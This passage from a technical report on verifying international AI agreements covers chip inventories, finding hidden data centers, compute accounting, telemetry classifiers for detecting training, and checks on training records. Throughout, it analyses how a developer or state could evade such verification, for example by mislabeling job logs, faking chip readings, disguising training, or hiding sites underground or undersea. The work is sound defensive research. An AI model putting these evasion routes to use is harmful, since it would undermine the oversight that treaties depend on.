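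Smuggling can make a dishonest declaration look better than an honest one. If official records leave out smuggled chips, a state that hides them will match the records, while a state that declares them will appear to have too many. The country that officially bought the chips will appear to have too few. A verifier therefore needs to compare declarations with records for every country on the smuggling route, which is much easier under a broad treaty than under an agreement between two states. The verifier may also need to offer an amnesty, because an owner who declares smuggled chips is admitting to a crime.

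### Who had the chips at the time

A list of today's hardware isn't enough for a history of training, because a developer that rented 8,000 chips throughout 2024 and then returned them could truthfully leave them out. Some of the largest developers normally rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company. In September 2026 it published separate estimates of who uses computing power (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these cover only five developers.

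The verifier therefore needs a dated history for each group of chips, showing who owned them, who used them and where they were in each period. The cloud provider and the developer can supply these histories separately. In the example, the provider's bills would show 8,000 chips for twelve months, or 96,000 chip-months. If the developer declares only ten months, 16,000 chip-months are missing. Running at half their peak speed, H100s could do about 2e25 FLOP in 16,000 chip-months.

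Rental chains make chips harder to count. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers, so the smaller company, Microsoft and the customer might all declare the same chips. A joint venture may own a data center that people associate with a well-known tenant. Some owners have borrowed money against their chips, and a lender is likely to have its own list of the chips it could seize.

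The public record is less complete for earlier years. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data is weaker before 2023, and it has no figures for Google's TPUs before that year. A verifier checking earlier years will depend on asset registers, leases and cloud invoices, if the companies still have them.

### Registries and chips that report their location

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry of chip locations. A registry would make the next baseline much easier to establish, but the data to fill it has to come from the first baseline.

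Chips could eventually report their own location. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracts that key can make another computer answer from an approved location while the real chip is used elsewhere.

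The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips before companies could export them. A rule like this would not cover chips that are already abroad or that never leave the country. Scher and colleagues expected mechanisms that could resist a capable state to take another two to five years to develop. Older chips would need a software update, which their owners could refuse. Bundling the update with security fixes might persuade an ordinary company, but not a government with a secret project.

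To establish a first baseline, inspectors would have to visit data centers and count the chips. Scher and colleagues propose sending people to the major sites on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. Inspectors also need to record serial numbers, because otherwise an owner with two data centers could truck the same servers from one to the other and have them counted twice.

### Finding a data center nobody declared

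Whether anyone will notice a hidden data center depends largely on its size. The signs in the table come mainly from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the deadlines come from the timetable in Scher and colleagues' proposal. The training times assume H100s running at half their top speed at 16-bit precision.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for a 1e24-FLOP run | Signs outside the building | Proposed deadline for monitoring |
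|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 6 hours | Large substations, transmission lines and a strong heat signature | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 23 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | Day 100 |

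Cooling equipment is the main thing to look for in satellite images. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. The cooling equipment no longer stands out if the data center is a tenth the size of one with ten thousand H100s.

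The best published test of satellite detection is small. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

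Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centers draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Inspectors would have few data centers above 10 MW to check. A 2023 estimate put the number at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, though this was probably an undercount. But a hundred chips draw no more power than many ordinary businesses, and there are millions of those. If a screening program wrongly flagged 1% of a million customers, inspectors would have 10,000 buildings to visit. Some large, steady loads come from cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 MW. A state could also put chips inside a factory that already uses that much power, which is why Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter.

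Building a data center leaves evidence that operating one may not, because builders need permits, transformers, chillers and specialized contractors. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers for their records. Baker and colleagues also want checks that declared data centers don't contain hidden rooms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements, neither of which is reliable enough alone. Archived images are especially useful for a baseline because they can show when a building went up, when its cooling equipment arrived and whether a now empty site was once busy.

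Underwater data centers test how far concealment could go. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed. Supplying its 150 to 200 MW through a cable would be routine, and seawater would cool it well. It would be hard to find once running, because its heat would seldom show at the surface except in shallow, calm water. The owner's main problem would be repairs, because some common faults need a person to unplug or clean a part. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

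Building the cluster would also attract attention. Making the pressure vessels takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely put a secret data center underground or disguise it as an industrial site. That makes sense, but these most plausible hiding places also have the least published evidence about detection.

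Using public methods, Epoch AI can currently assign 78% of the 20.2 million chips to a company, but its catalog of large data centers gives locations for only about 15%. The catalog targets only the biggest sites, so a serious search would find more. A national regulator could do most of that search by demanding sales records, leases and electricity bills. A foreign government can use satellites without permission, but it needs the other state's cooperation to get utility data or fly aircraft low over its territory.

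Combining methods helps when they fail for different reasons. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that each slice covers another's holes. If three independent methods each miss 40% of hidden sites, all three together miss only 6.4%. But several methods can miss the same site for related reasons. Burying a data center hides its cooling from both satellites and aircraft, and chips bought from smugglers won't appear in its owner's purchase records. Tips from employees and intelligence agencies matter most for these sites.

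### Checking the list by sampling

Inspectors can check servers at random, as with missiles. For a long list, the chance of finding at least one false entry simplifies to about:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors check n entries at random and a share p of all entries are false, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of servers are misdeclared, checking 300 gives them a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance. If only 0.1% are misdeclared, the same 300 checks give about a 26% chance, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

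A small percentage of a national list can be a lot of hardware. If a country declares a million servers with eight chips each, 0.1% is 8,000 chips, enough for a 1e24-FLOP run in about three days. The verifier should therefore start with the smallest number of chips it must not miss and calculate the sample size from that.

The formula also assumes that an inspector recognizes every false entry. If inspectors spot only half of them, 300 checks catch a 1% misdeclaration 78% of the time instead of 95%. Inspectors will also be tempted to save travel by checking many servers at a few sites. If all the false entries are at one of a hundred sites and inspectors visit ten, they have a 10% chance of visiting that site, however many servers they check at each one.

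Sampling the declared list cannot reveal a site missing from it, but inspectors can partly get around this by picking random serial numbers from manufacturers' sales records and asking where each chip is now. If 1% of the chips sold are missing from the declarations, tracing 300 gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Scher and colleagues propose that international inspectors spot-check samples of sales data, which would also spare companies from revealing their whole customer list. The method works only for chips in the sales records, so it would miss chips from a secret factory.

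### Whether old chips are worth finding

Growth figures support the objection that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the computing power of the world's total stock grew at that rate, today's chips would provide 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

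Even so, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten's million unaccounted-for chips are about 5% of the 20.2 million, and would be only 0.3% of the world's stock after three years of such growth. But anyone who gathered 50,000 of them could finish a 1e24-FLOP run in about eleven hours. Chip failures would reduce the danger only slowly. If a tenth of the hidden chips broke each year, 59% would still work after five years, and one year of threefold improvement in training methods would more than make up for the loss.

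Tracking new chips makes the search for old ones easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can reach hidden sites, the verifier has to find the existing ones only once, when the agreement starts. They also expect this search to become impractical before the other parts of verification do, because better training methods keep shrinking the cluster that the verifier has to find.

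## Reconciling past computing capacity with declared training runs

Once a verifier has a dated list of the developer's chips, it can use compute accounting, which means calculating the chips' total capacity, subtracting every declared use and examining what is left. Baker and colleagues would ideally like the declared uses to account for 100% of capacity, but a lower figure is enough if the unexplained capacity is too small for a large hidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that keeps a registry of what its chips did and uses it to show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

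Both proposals concern current activity, where the verifier can install meters and send inspectors. For a baseline of past activity, the verifier has to do the same calculation from whatever records the developer and its suppliers kept.

### The basic sum

The first step is to estimate capacity:

capacity = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, which is always below 100% because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The verifier then subtracts the uses:

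unexplained remainder = capacity − training − experiments − inference − non-AI work − idle time

Inference means running a finished model, whether to answer customers, generate training data or help the developer's own staff. Non-AI work might be a physics simulation or video processing. Idle time includes hours when a chip is under repair or has no job to run.

A verifier can easily subtract idle time twice. If 40% is the chips' average utilization over the whole year, it already accounts for idle hours. If it is their average utilization while working, the verifier has to subtract idle hours separately.

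The number of chips also changes during the year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If a developer's chip count grew fourfold over the year at a constant percentage rate, multiplying the December count by a full year would overstate capacity by about 85%. The verifier should therefore calculate capacity for each month and add the results.

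An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a verifier that assumes all work was 16-bit could miss half the computation in an 8-bit run.

### A year of 100,000 chips

Suppose a developer had 100,000 chips for a year, each with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second, about that of an H100. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so:

100,000 × 1e15 × 31.5 million = 3.15e27 FLOP

At 40% utilization, the chips could have done 1.26e27 FLOP. If the verifier knows the utilization only to within five percentage points, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.10e27 to 1.42e27. That error of about 1.6e26 in either direction is nearly eight times the size of a 2e25 training run. A 1e24 run, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is 0.08% of the 1.26e27 estimate.

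Five points is also optimistic, because utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers wrote the software. Checking a single total for a whole company can expose a developer that accounts for only half of its capacity, but it cannot expose one hidden run.

### Counting chip-hours instead

The verifier can avoid most of this error by counting chip-hours. Large clusters use a program called a job scheduler to assign chips to jobs. Its log normally records how many chips each job used and when the job started and finished. Operators usually give each chip to one large job at a time, so the verifier can add up the hours without knowing how efficiently the chips ran.

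The 100,000 chips supplied 876 million chip-hours over the year. An invented developer might account for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | 90 | 10.3% |
| Experiments and small runs | 260 | 29.7% |
| Generating training data and running models for staff | 100 | 11.4% |
| Answering customers | 300 | 34.2% |
| Non-AI work | 6 | 0.7% |
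| Idle, under repair or waiting for a job | 105 | 12.0% |
| Unexplained remainder | 15 | 1.7% |
| Total | 876 | 100% |

Even a remainder of 1.7%, or 15 million chip-hours, is enough for a 2e25 FLOP training run, since it provides 2.2e25 FLOP at 40% utilization.

Job records make the total more precise. If the verifier can count the hours to within 0.5%, the error is 4.4 million chip-hours, or 6.3e24 FLOP. This is 25 times smaller than the error in the estimate based on utilization, but a developer could still hide six runs of 1e24 FLOP each within it.

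A training run is far easier to notice if the verifier divides the records by month and by building. A 1e24 FLOP run takes about 694,000 chip-hours at 40% utilization. That is only 0.08% of the company's computing capacity for the year, but if the run lasted four weeks in a hall of 10,000 chips, it used about 10% of that hall's capacity during those weeks.

Where the missing hours fall also matters. If 15 million chip-hours are missing in small amounts from every building throughout the year, the most likely cause is poor record-keeping. If the same total comes from 10,000 chips in one building over 62 days, it looks like a training run. However, a careful developer could spread a run over several sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect anyone covertly breaking an agreement to try this. Small, evenly spread gaps are therefore reassuring but don't rule out a hidden run.

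The labels in the log may also be false. A developer could record a hidden run as customer service or idle time, and the hours would still add up to 876 million. Baker and colleagues suggest moving non-AI work to other chips or examining its code, but for work that finished last year, only examining the code is possible. A separate test, which uses the model itself, checks whether a job recorded as a particular training run really was that run.

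### Spare time inside a declared run

A developer can also hide training inside the hours it declares for a legitimate run, by claiming that the run was slower than it was. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest crediting each run only with the hours it would have needed if it had been efficient:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

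For example, a declared run of 6.4e24 FLOP that used 4.52 million H100 chip-hours would have a utilization of 40%. If the verifier thinks a competent team would have reached 50%, it counts only 3.62 million chip-hours toward the run and adds the other 0.9 million to the unexplained remainder. At 50% utilization, those 0.9 million chip-hours could supply another 1.6e24 FLOP, which is more than Scher and colleagues would allow for any new run.

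But the developer may simply have been inefficient. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about 50%, whereas Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for the pre-training of two Chinese companies' models. If the verifier insisted on 50%, an honest developer that achieved 30% would have 40% of its training hours unexplained.

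Baker and colleagues would have the verifier help developers reach the assumed efficiency in future runs. A past run's efficiency can't be changed, so a baseline should rely on the speed that the developer's own logs recorded during the run. The verifier can then compare that speed with what similar teams achieved on similar chips, and ask about unusually slow runs.

Chips also repeat some work during training, because they often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. A count of operations based on the model's size and data omits these repeats. In a common case, the chips do eight operations for every six counted, so a run declared at 6e24 FLOP actually took 8e24. A verifier that estimated the chips' activity from their power use could mistake the extra 2e24 FLOP for a hidden run.

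### Which old records to trust

The table ranks records by how hard it would be for a developer to alter them after the event, with the hardest first. The ranking depends mainly on who else holds a copy.

| Record | Who else is likely to hold it | What it shows | Likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter readings | Power company | Total electricity use, often hour by hour | Years |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud provider, banks | Chips rented, and for how long | Years, because of tax and company law |
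| Audited accounts | Auditors, investors, tax office | Yearly spending on compute | Many years |
| Network logs | Cloud provider, if the chips were rented | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | Often only weeks in full detail |
| Job-scheduler logs | Cloud provider, if it ran the scheduler | Each job's chips, start and finish | As long as the administrator kept them |

Outside records still can't show what the chips were doing. A scheduler log can list every job, but the developer's staff can edit it. The developer also controls the network logs, but faking months of traffic among thousands of machines would take more work than renaming a job.

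The verifier can use the outside records to check the developer's own logs. Cloud invoices, for example, show how many chip-hours the scheduler log should add up to. A shortfall in the log doesn't prove there was a hidden run, because invoices usually cover reserved time, and the chips may have been idle for some of it.

Electricity records are useful for testing a claim that chips were idle. Chips draw much less power when idle, so if the log shows every chip in a building idle for a month but the building's electricity use never fell, the log is probably wrong. Meter readings can't identify a training run, but they make it harder to hide one by reporting the chips as idle.

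It is much harder to work out from a power bill how many operations the chips did. Baker and colleagues explain that the energy per operation varies with factors including the type of work, the chip's temperature and its clock speed. They note that when Meta trained Llama 3, the chips' output varied by 1–2% with the time of day. A run of 1e24 operations would account for about 0.08% of the example company's yearly electricity use, much less than this variation.

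The same power reading can also fit several kinds of work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. According to the readings, the first did either 100 units of task A or 200 of task B, and the second did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, and has results that match. In fact it did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so half its work is missing from the declaration. The verifier can prevent this by rejecting declarations that assign work to servers so inefficiently, but this requires readings for each server, which the power company doesn't have.

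A utility meter also does not record electricity that a data center generates itself, so the verifier would need the fuel bills for any gas turbines or backup generators on the site.

Invoices are most useful for developers that rent computing capacity. A company that owns its data centers, as Google does, has purchase records for its chips but no outside bill for each month of use. A developer and its provider may both want to hide something, so the verifier should compare the invoices with the payments.

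A company's financial accounts can provide a rough ceiling on how many chip-hours it bought, found by dividing its yearly compute spending by the price of a chip-hour. But Denain and Wu use a price range of $1.50 to $3, so price alone makes the ceiling uncertain by a factor of two. Accounts are better for finding large omissions from the declaration, such as a payment to a cloud provider.

After a year or more, the verifier will probably still have the meter readings, invoices and accounts. The internal logs may be gone, especially the detailed ones, because engineers use them mainly to fix faults. Job records are much smaller. A million of them at 500 bytes each take up half a gigabyte, so the cost of storage is not a good reason to delete them. If they are gone, the verifier can look for backups, and for the budgets and spreadsheets that managers used to divide chips among teams. Without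 any of these, it can set an upper limit on how much the developer trained but has little chance of finding out what the training was.

### Most research computing is not final training

The remainder is hard to interpret because developers use a substantial share of their research computing for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, plus $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced.

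This estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents, which included projections for the last quarter of that year, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished them.

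The cost of the final runs is uncertain too. For GPT-4.5, the largest of them, Epoch AI used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Together, these ranges imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the high figure would leave most of the $5 billion for other work.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show the same pattern. Both published their research computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these costs with estimates for the models each company released, and found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Spending ranged widely, from $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai to $5 billion at OpenAI. Three companies are a small sample, but there is no obvious reason to think others work very differently.

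These figures are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail, engineers stop to fix mistakes, and chips sit idle between tests. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

A developer that declared only its final runs would leave about 90% of its research spending unexplained but might have done nothing wrong, so the verifier can't treat a large amount of other research as suspicious in itself. The verifier also can't accept "research" as a sufficient explanation, because that category includes the unreleased models it is looking for.

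A developer could easily hide a training run in this category. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a 2e25 FLOP run on H100s costs about $28 million, or 0.6% of the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research. A 1e24 FLOP run would cost about $1.4 million.

As spending on computing grows, the same unexplained percentage can cover larger training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a verifier could account for 99% of that, the remaining $500 million would equal what OpenAI spent on all the final training runs for its 2024 models.

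The categories are also changing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) is doubling roughly every month. Running these agents is inference, but the company uses it for research, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. A verifier that compared 2026 with the 2024 split could mistake this new use for hidden training. It would be better to set the categories in advance and require the developer to put every job in one of them.

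### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if a verifier could tell from a chip's behavior whether it was training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* using telemetry, the readings chips automatically produce about their own condition.

Rahman and Tajdari carried out about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They recorded nine readings every second, such as power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Nvidia's chips already report these readings, so collecting them doesn't slow the work, and they don't reveal a model's weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari used the recordings to build a classifier that labeled each 30-second stretch as training or something else.

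The classifier was 98.2% accurate. It correctly identified 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other workloads. On ordinary workloads, it was at least 99% accurate even on a chip model absent from the data used to build it.

Training on a piece of text needs roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. In training, the chips first process the text as they would during inference, then work backward to calculate how to change the weights. This second step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first. A developer can spread the energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it.

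Rahman and Tajdari also disguised some of the training, then alternately improved the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. It averaged about 92% on kinds of disguise it had no examples of. It did worse on two kinds made by someone who knew how the classifier worked, catching 87% of one and 43% of the other. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips together, and this result matters more because large models need many chips.

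The tests used at most eight chips in one machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands of machines. They covered only Nvidia chips released since 2020, so the results don't apply to Google's TPUs. Most importantly, the classifier works only if the readings are real. An owner who controls the software can fake them, and preventing this would require secure hardware that most data centers don't have.

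An error rate of 3.1% is also high for compute accounting. The example company declared 406 million chip-hours of inference and non-AI work. If the classifier mistook 3.1% of them for training, it would report about 12.6 million chip-hours of hidden training that never happened, nearly as many as a real 2e25 run would use. If the errors are scattered, a verifier could reduce the false alarms by looking only for chips that appear to be training for days at a time. More data won't help, though, if one unusual inference program always looks like training.

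The classifier also doesn't show which model a chip was training. It would correctly flag the company's 350 million chip-hours of declared training and experiments too. This method could therefore expose training recorded as customer service, but not a forbidden run recorded as an experiment.

Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic in 2024 about identifying work from outside measurements such as power use. They thought it would be difficult if a state was trying to deceive the verifier, but more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code and could collect reliably labeled examples. The newer results support the view that the measurements contain enough information to identify the work, but they don't resolve the harder problem of a state that can fake the measurements.

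### What works on stored data

Several of the strongest methods have to be in place while the chips are running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. Such devices could be used to verify how much computing went into a model, or that a group of chips had never trained a model above a set size, but only for work done after they were installed.

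*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes devices that can be added to existing data centers. They would copy the traffic between machines and give the verifier hashes of it. The developer would store the traffic, and the verifier could later pick random samples to examine in a secure room. Although most of the checking would happen later, the traffic must be copied and hashed when it is sent, so the method can't check computing done before the devices were installed.

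The draft also argues that totals, such as the compute used to train a model, are too crude to detect hidden development, and that a verifier needs evidence of each task. That is a reasonable standard for a treaty that controls how people use AI. No baseline could meet it for the past, but a baseline only has to establish which large runs took place and whether enough computing capacity was left for others.

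Chip telemetry is the most promising exception. The classifier by Rahman and Tajdari works on recorded readings, so a verifier could apply it to last year's readings if the developer had kept them. The developer could have edited old readings, but a verifier could compare them with the electricity bill. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison on a desktop computer, using a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary work, each extra watt in the chip's own reading came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. Some disguised training also made the rest of the computer work harder, which showed up at the wall but not in the chip's readings.

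A developer that replaced a data center's old readings with false ones would have to keep their total close to the power company's record for each hour. It could still record one kind of work as another that used the same amount of power, so this check makes forgery harder but not impossible.

All of this depends on the developer keeping the readings, which would be cheap. Nine four-byte readings a second from each of 100,000 chips come to about 114 terabytes a year. Storing one copy would cost a little over $5,000 at the storage price that Baker and colleagues use.

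## Testing declared training runs against the models and their records

Compute accounting can show that a developer's chips had time for the training runs it declared. But the verifier needs the model and its training transcript to check that a job in the log was the run the developer says it was, and that the job produced the model now in the developer's files.

### Repeating part of a run

Training changes the weights in many small steps, each using one batch of data. A verifier who has a checkpoint, the code and the data used next can repeat the steps that followed and check whether they produce the next checkpoint. This method, called re-execution, tests the data, the settings and both checkpoints at once. The verifier can also count the operations in the repeated segment and scale that count up to the whole run. The result should roughly match the declared FLOP.

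An honest repeat of a training run seldom gives exactly the same weights, because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips group them differently, so their results differ slightly, and these differences build up over later training steps.

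The verifier therefore has to allow for some error. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compare the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = distance between repeated and declared checkpoints ÷ average distance moved in the two versions

If the weights moved 100 units in the declared segment and 98 in the repeat, and the two results are 3 units apart, the error is 3 divided by the average movement of 99, or about 3%. To decide how much error to accept, the verifier can repeat one segment several times and measure how much honest repeats differ. A higher limit reduces false accusations but lets more small falsifications through.

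Re-execution also requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit suggests re-running the training on a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The developer loads the files there, the cluster confirms that they match the hashes submitted earlier, and the verifier learns only whether the test succeeded. A national regulator could instead use its legal powers to examine the files directly. Two rival states would probably need the shared cluster and would have to agree on whose chips to use.

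### How much to repeat

Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every run in full would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits. It can instead repeat a random sample of segments. If a run has 1,000 equal segments and 10 are false, the government must repeat about 260 for a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. For a run of 4.52 million chip-hours, like the specimen entry in the declaration, the check takes about 1.2 million chip-hours, or $2.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

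Suppose a run is divided into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats a random sample of them. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, the verifier has to repeat 29 segments if 100 are false, but 950 if only one is. Re-execution therefore takes little compute to catch a developer that invented much of a run, but a great deal to find one small change.

Saving checkpoints more often reduces how much of the run the verifier has to repeat. With ten times as many checkpoints, the same false 1% of the run would fill 100 of 10,000 shorter segments, and the verifier would repeat about 294 segments, or 3% of the run instead of 26%. Each checkpoint of the specimen model is about a terabyte, so storing 10,000 would cost roughly $450,000 at the storage price used earlier, which is less than the verifier would save on a single audit.

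The verifier can look for suspicious segments as well as sampling them at random. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of a test run, the weights moved unusually far between the checkpoints before and after it.

### Snapshots from the chips themselves

A training transcript can be internally consistent and still misdescribe what the chips did. In Shavit's 2023 scheme, chips take hashed snapshots at random moments, which link the transcript to the chips' actual activity. At the rate in Shavit's example, one snapshot per chip every ten days, a month-long run on 1,000 chips would produce about 3,000 snapshots.

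An inspector later picks chips at random, reads the hashes and asks the developer for the transcript of the training run that produced each hash. The verifier reruns a few segments of the training to check that the transcript is genuine and leads to the recorded snapshot. If the developer can't supply a matching transcript, the inspector has evidence of undeclared training.

The scheme can't verify the past runs in a first baseline because the chips have to record the snapshots during training, but it would make later declarations much easier to check.

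Shavit also suggests that the verifier keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. This does help with old runs, because a developer that submits its hashes early can't tailor a false record to pass tests it hasn't seen.

### Proof of training data

Research on checking transcripts began with proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers show that they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers soon defeated early proof-of-learning schemes with forged records. Choi and colleagues responded in 2023 with a stricter goal, proof of training data, which requires the developer to show which data produced a given set of weights.

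The first tool is a seed, the number from which a computer generates apparently random choices. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in a shuffled order. Under the scheme, the developer must calculate the seed from hashes of the entire dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order, so changing a single character of the data would change both completely. If the checkpoints fit the declared order much better than a random one, the developer almost certainly settled on that dataset before training began.

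The second tool relies on a temporary effect of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage is greatest immediately afterward and then fades. The verifier can measure it as:

memorization = average error on unseen text − error on the declared training text

If the developer says it used certain web pages between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, memorization of those pages should jump at the ninth. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data. This test runs the model without training it, so the verifier can apply it to every segment. When the new tests use 1% of the data, they take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

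Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also used published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The memorization effect appeared in both and was clearer in larger models, though it seemed weaker near the end of training. The test could detect when a run had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data.

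This test couldn't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier has no copy of that data to test. Re-execution did expose such additions, including one where data from a different source amounted to 5% of a segment. But a modest addition to a few segments could escape both tests, which is a serious weakness if the verifier is worried about a small dataset on dangerous pathogens.

The method also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training and the developer can't commit to that data in advance. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, since developers rely much more on reinforcement learning. The experiments were also small, with the GPT-2 run using about 7e18 FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less than a 1e24 FLOP run.

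### Verifiable training since 2025

Newer systems try to remove the rounding problem or to check a run as it happens. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes when several parties get different results from the same training. A referee narrows the disagreement to a small segment of the training and finds out who is wrong. The method works only if honest computers get identical results, so the software makes every chip add numbers in the same order. On a Llama model with about 1 billion weights, this added around 60% overhead to training.

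In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a complete pre-training run. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about four weeks. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat one of the 80,957 steps on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit. Because the comparison needs no tolerance, even a tiny undeclared change in a repeated step would show up.

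Donaghy and colleagues' software ran about five times slower than standard software on the same six machines. *OVIG* (2026) also concludes that exact repetition is difficult to use in training that engineers have optimized for speed. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which owns the software, and part of it is proprietary, so a suspicious verifier would want to inspect that part before trusting a match. The run used about 4e21 FLOP, below the 1e22 reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

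The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) provides less certainty but needs much less computation. At every update, it records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates as training continues. It writes everything to a signed record, which a verifier with a modest computer can check later. Repeating 1% of the updates would give about a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 300 updates.

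Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer with this system and used at most 11% more memory, though Liu and Sharma measured this over only 100 million tokens. When they tested the system's resistance to cheating on models with 100 million weights, it almost always caught data substitutions large enough to corrupt a model. It also reliably caught added data, which the 2023 memorization test misses.

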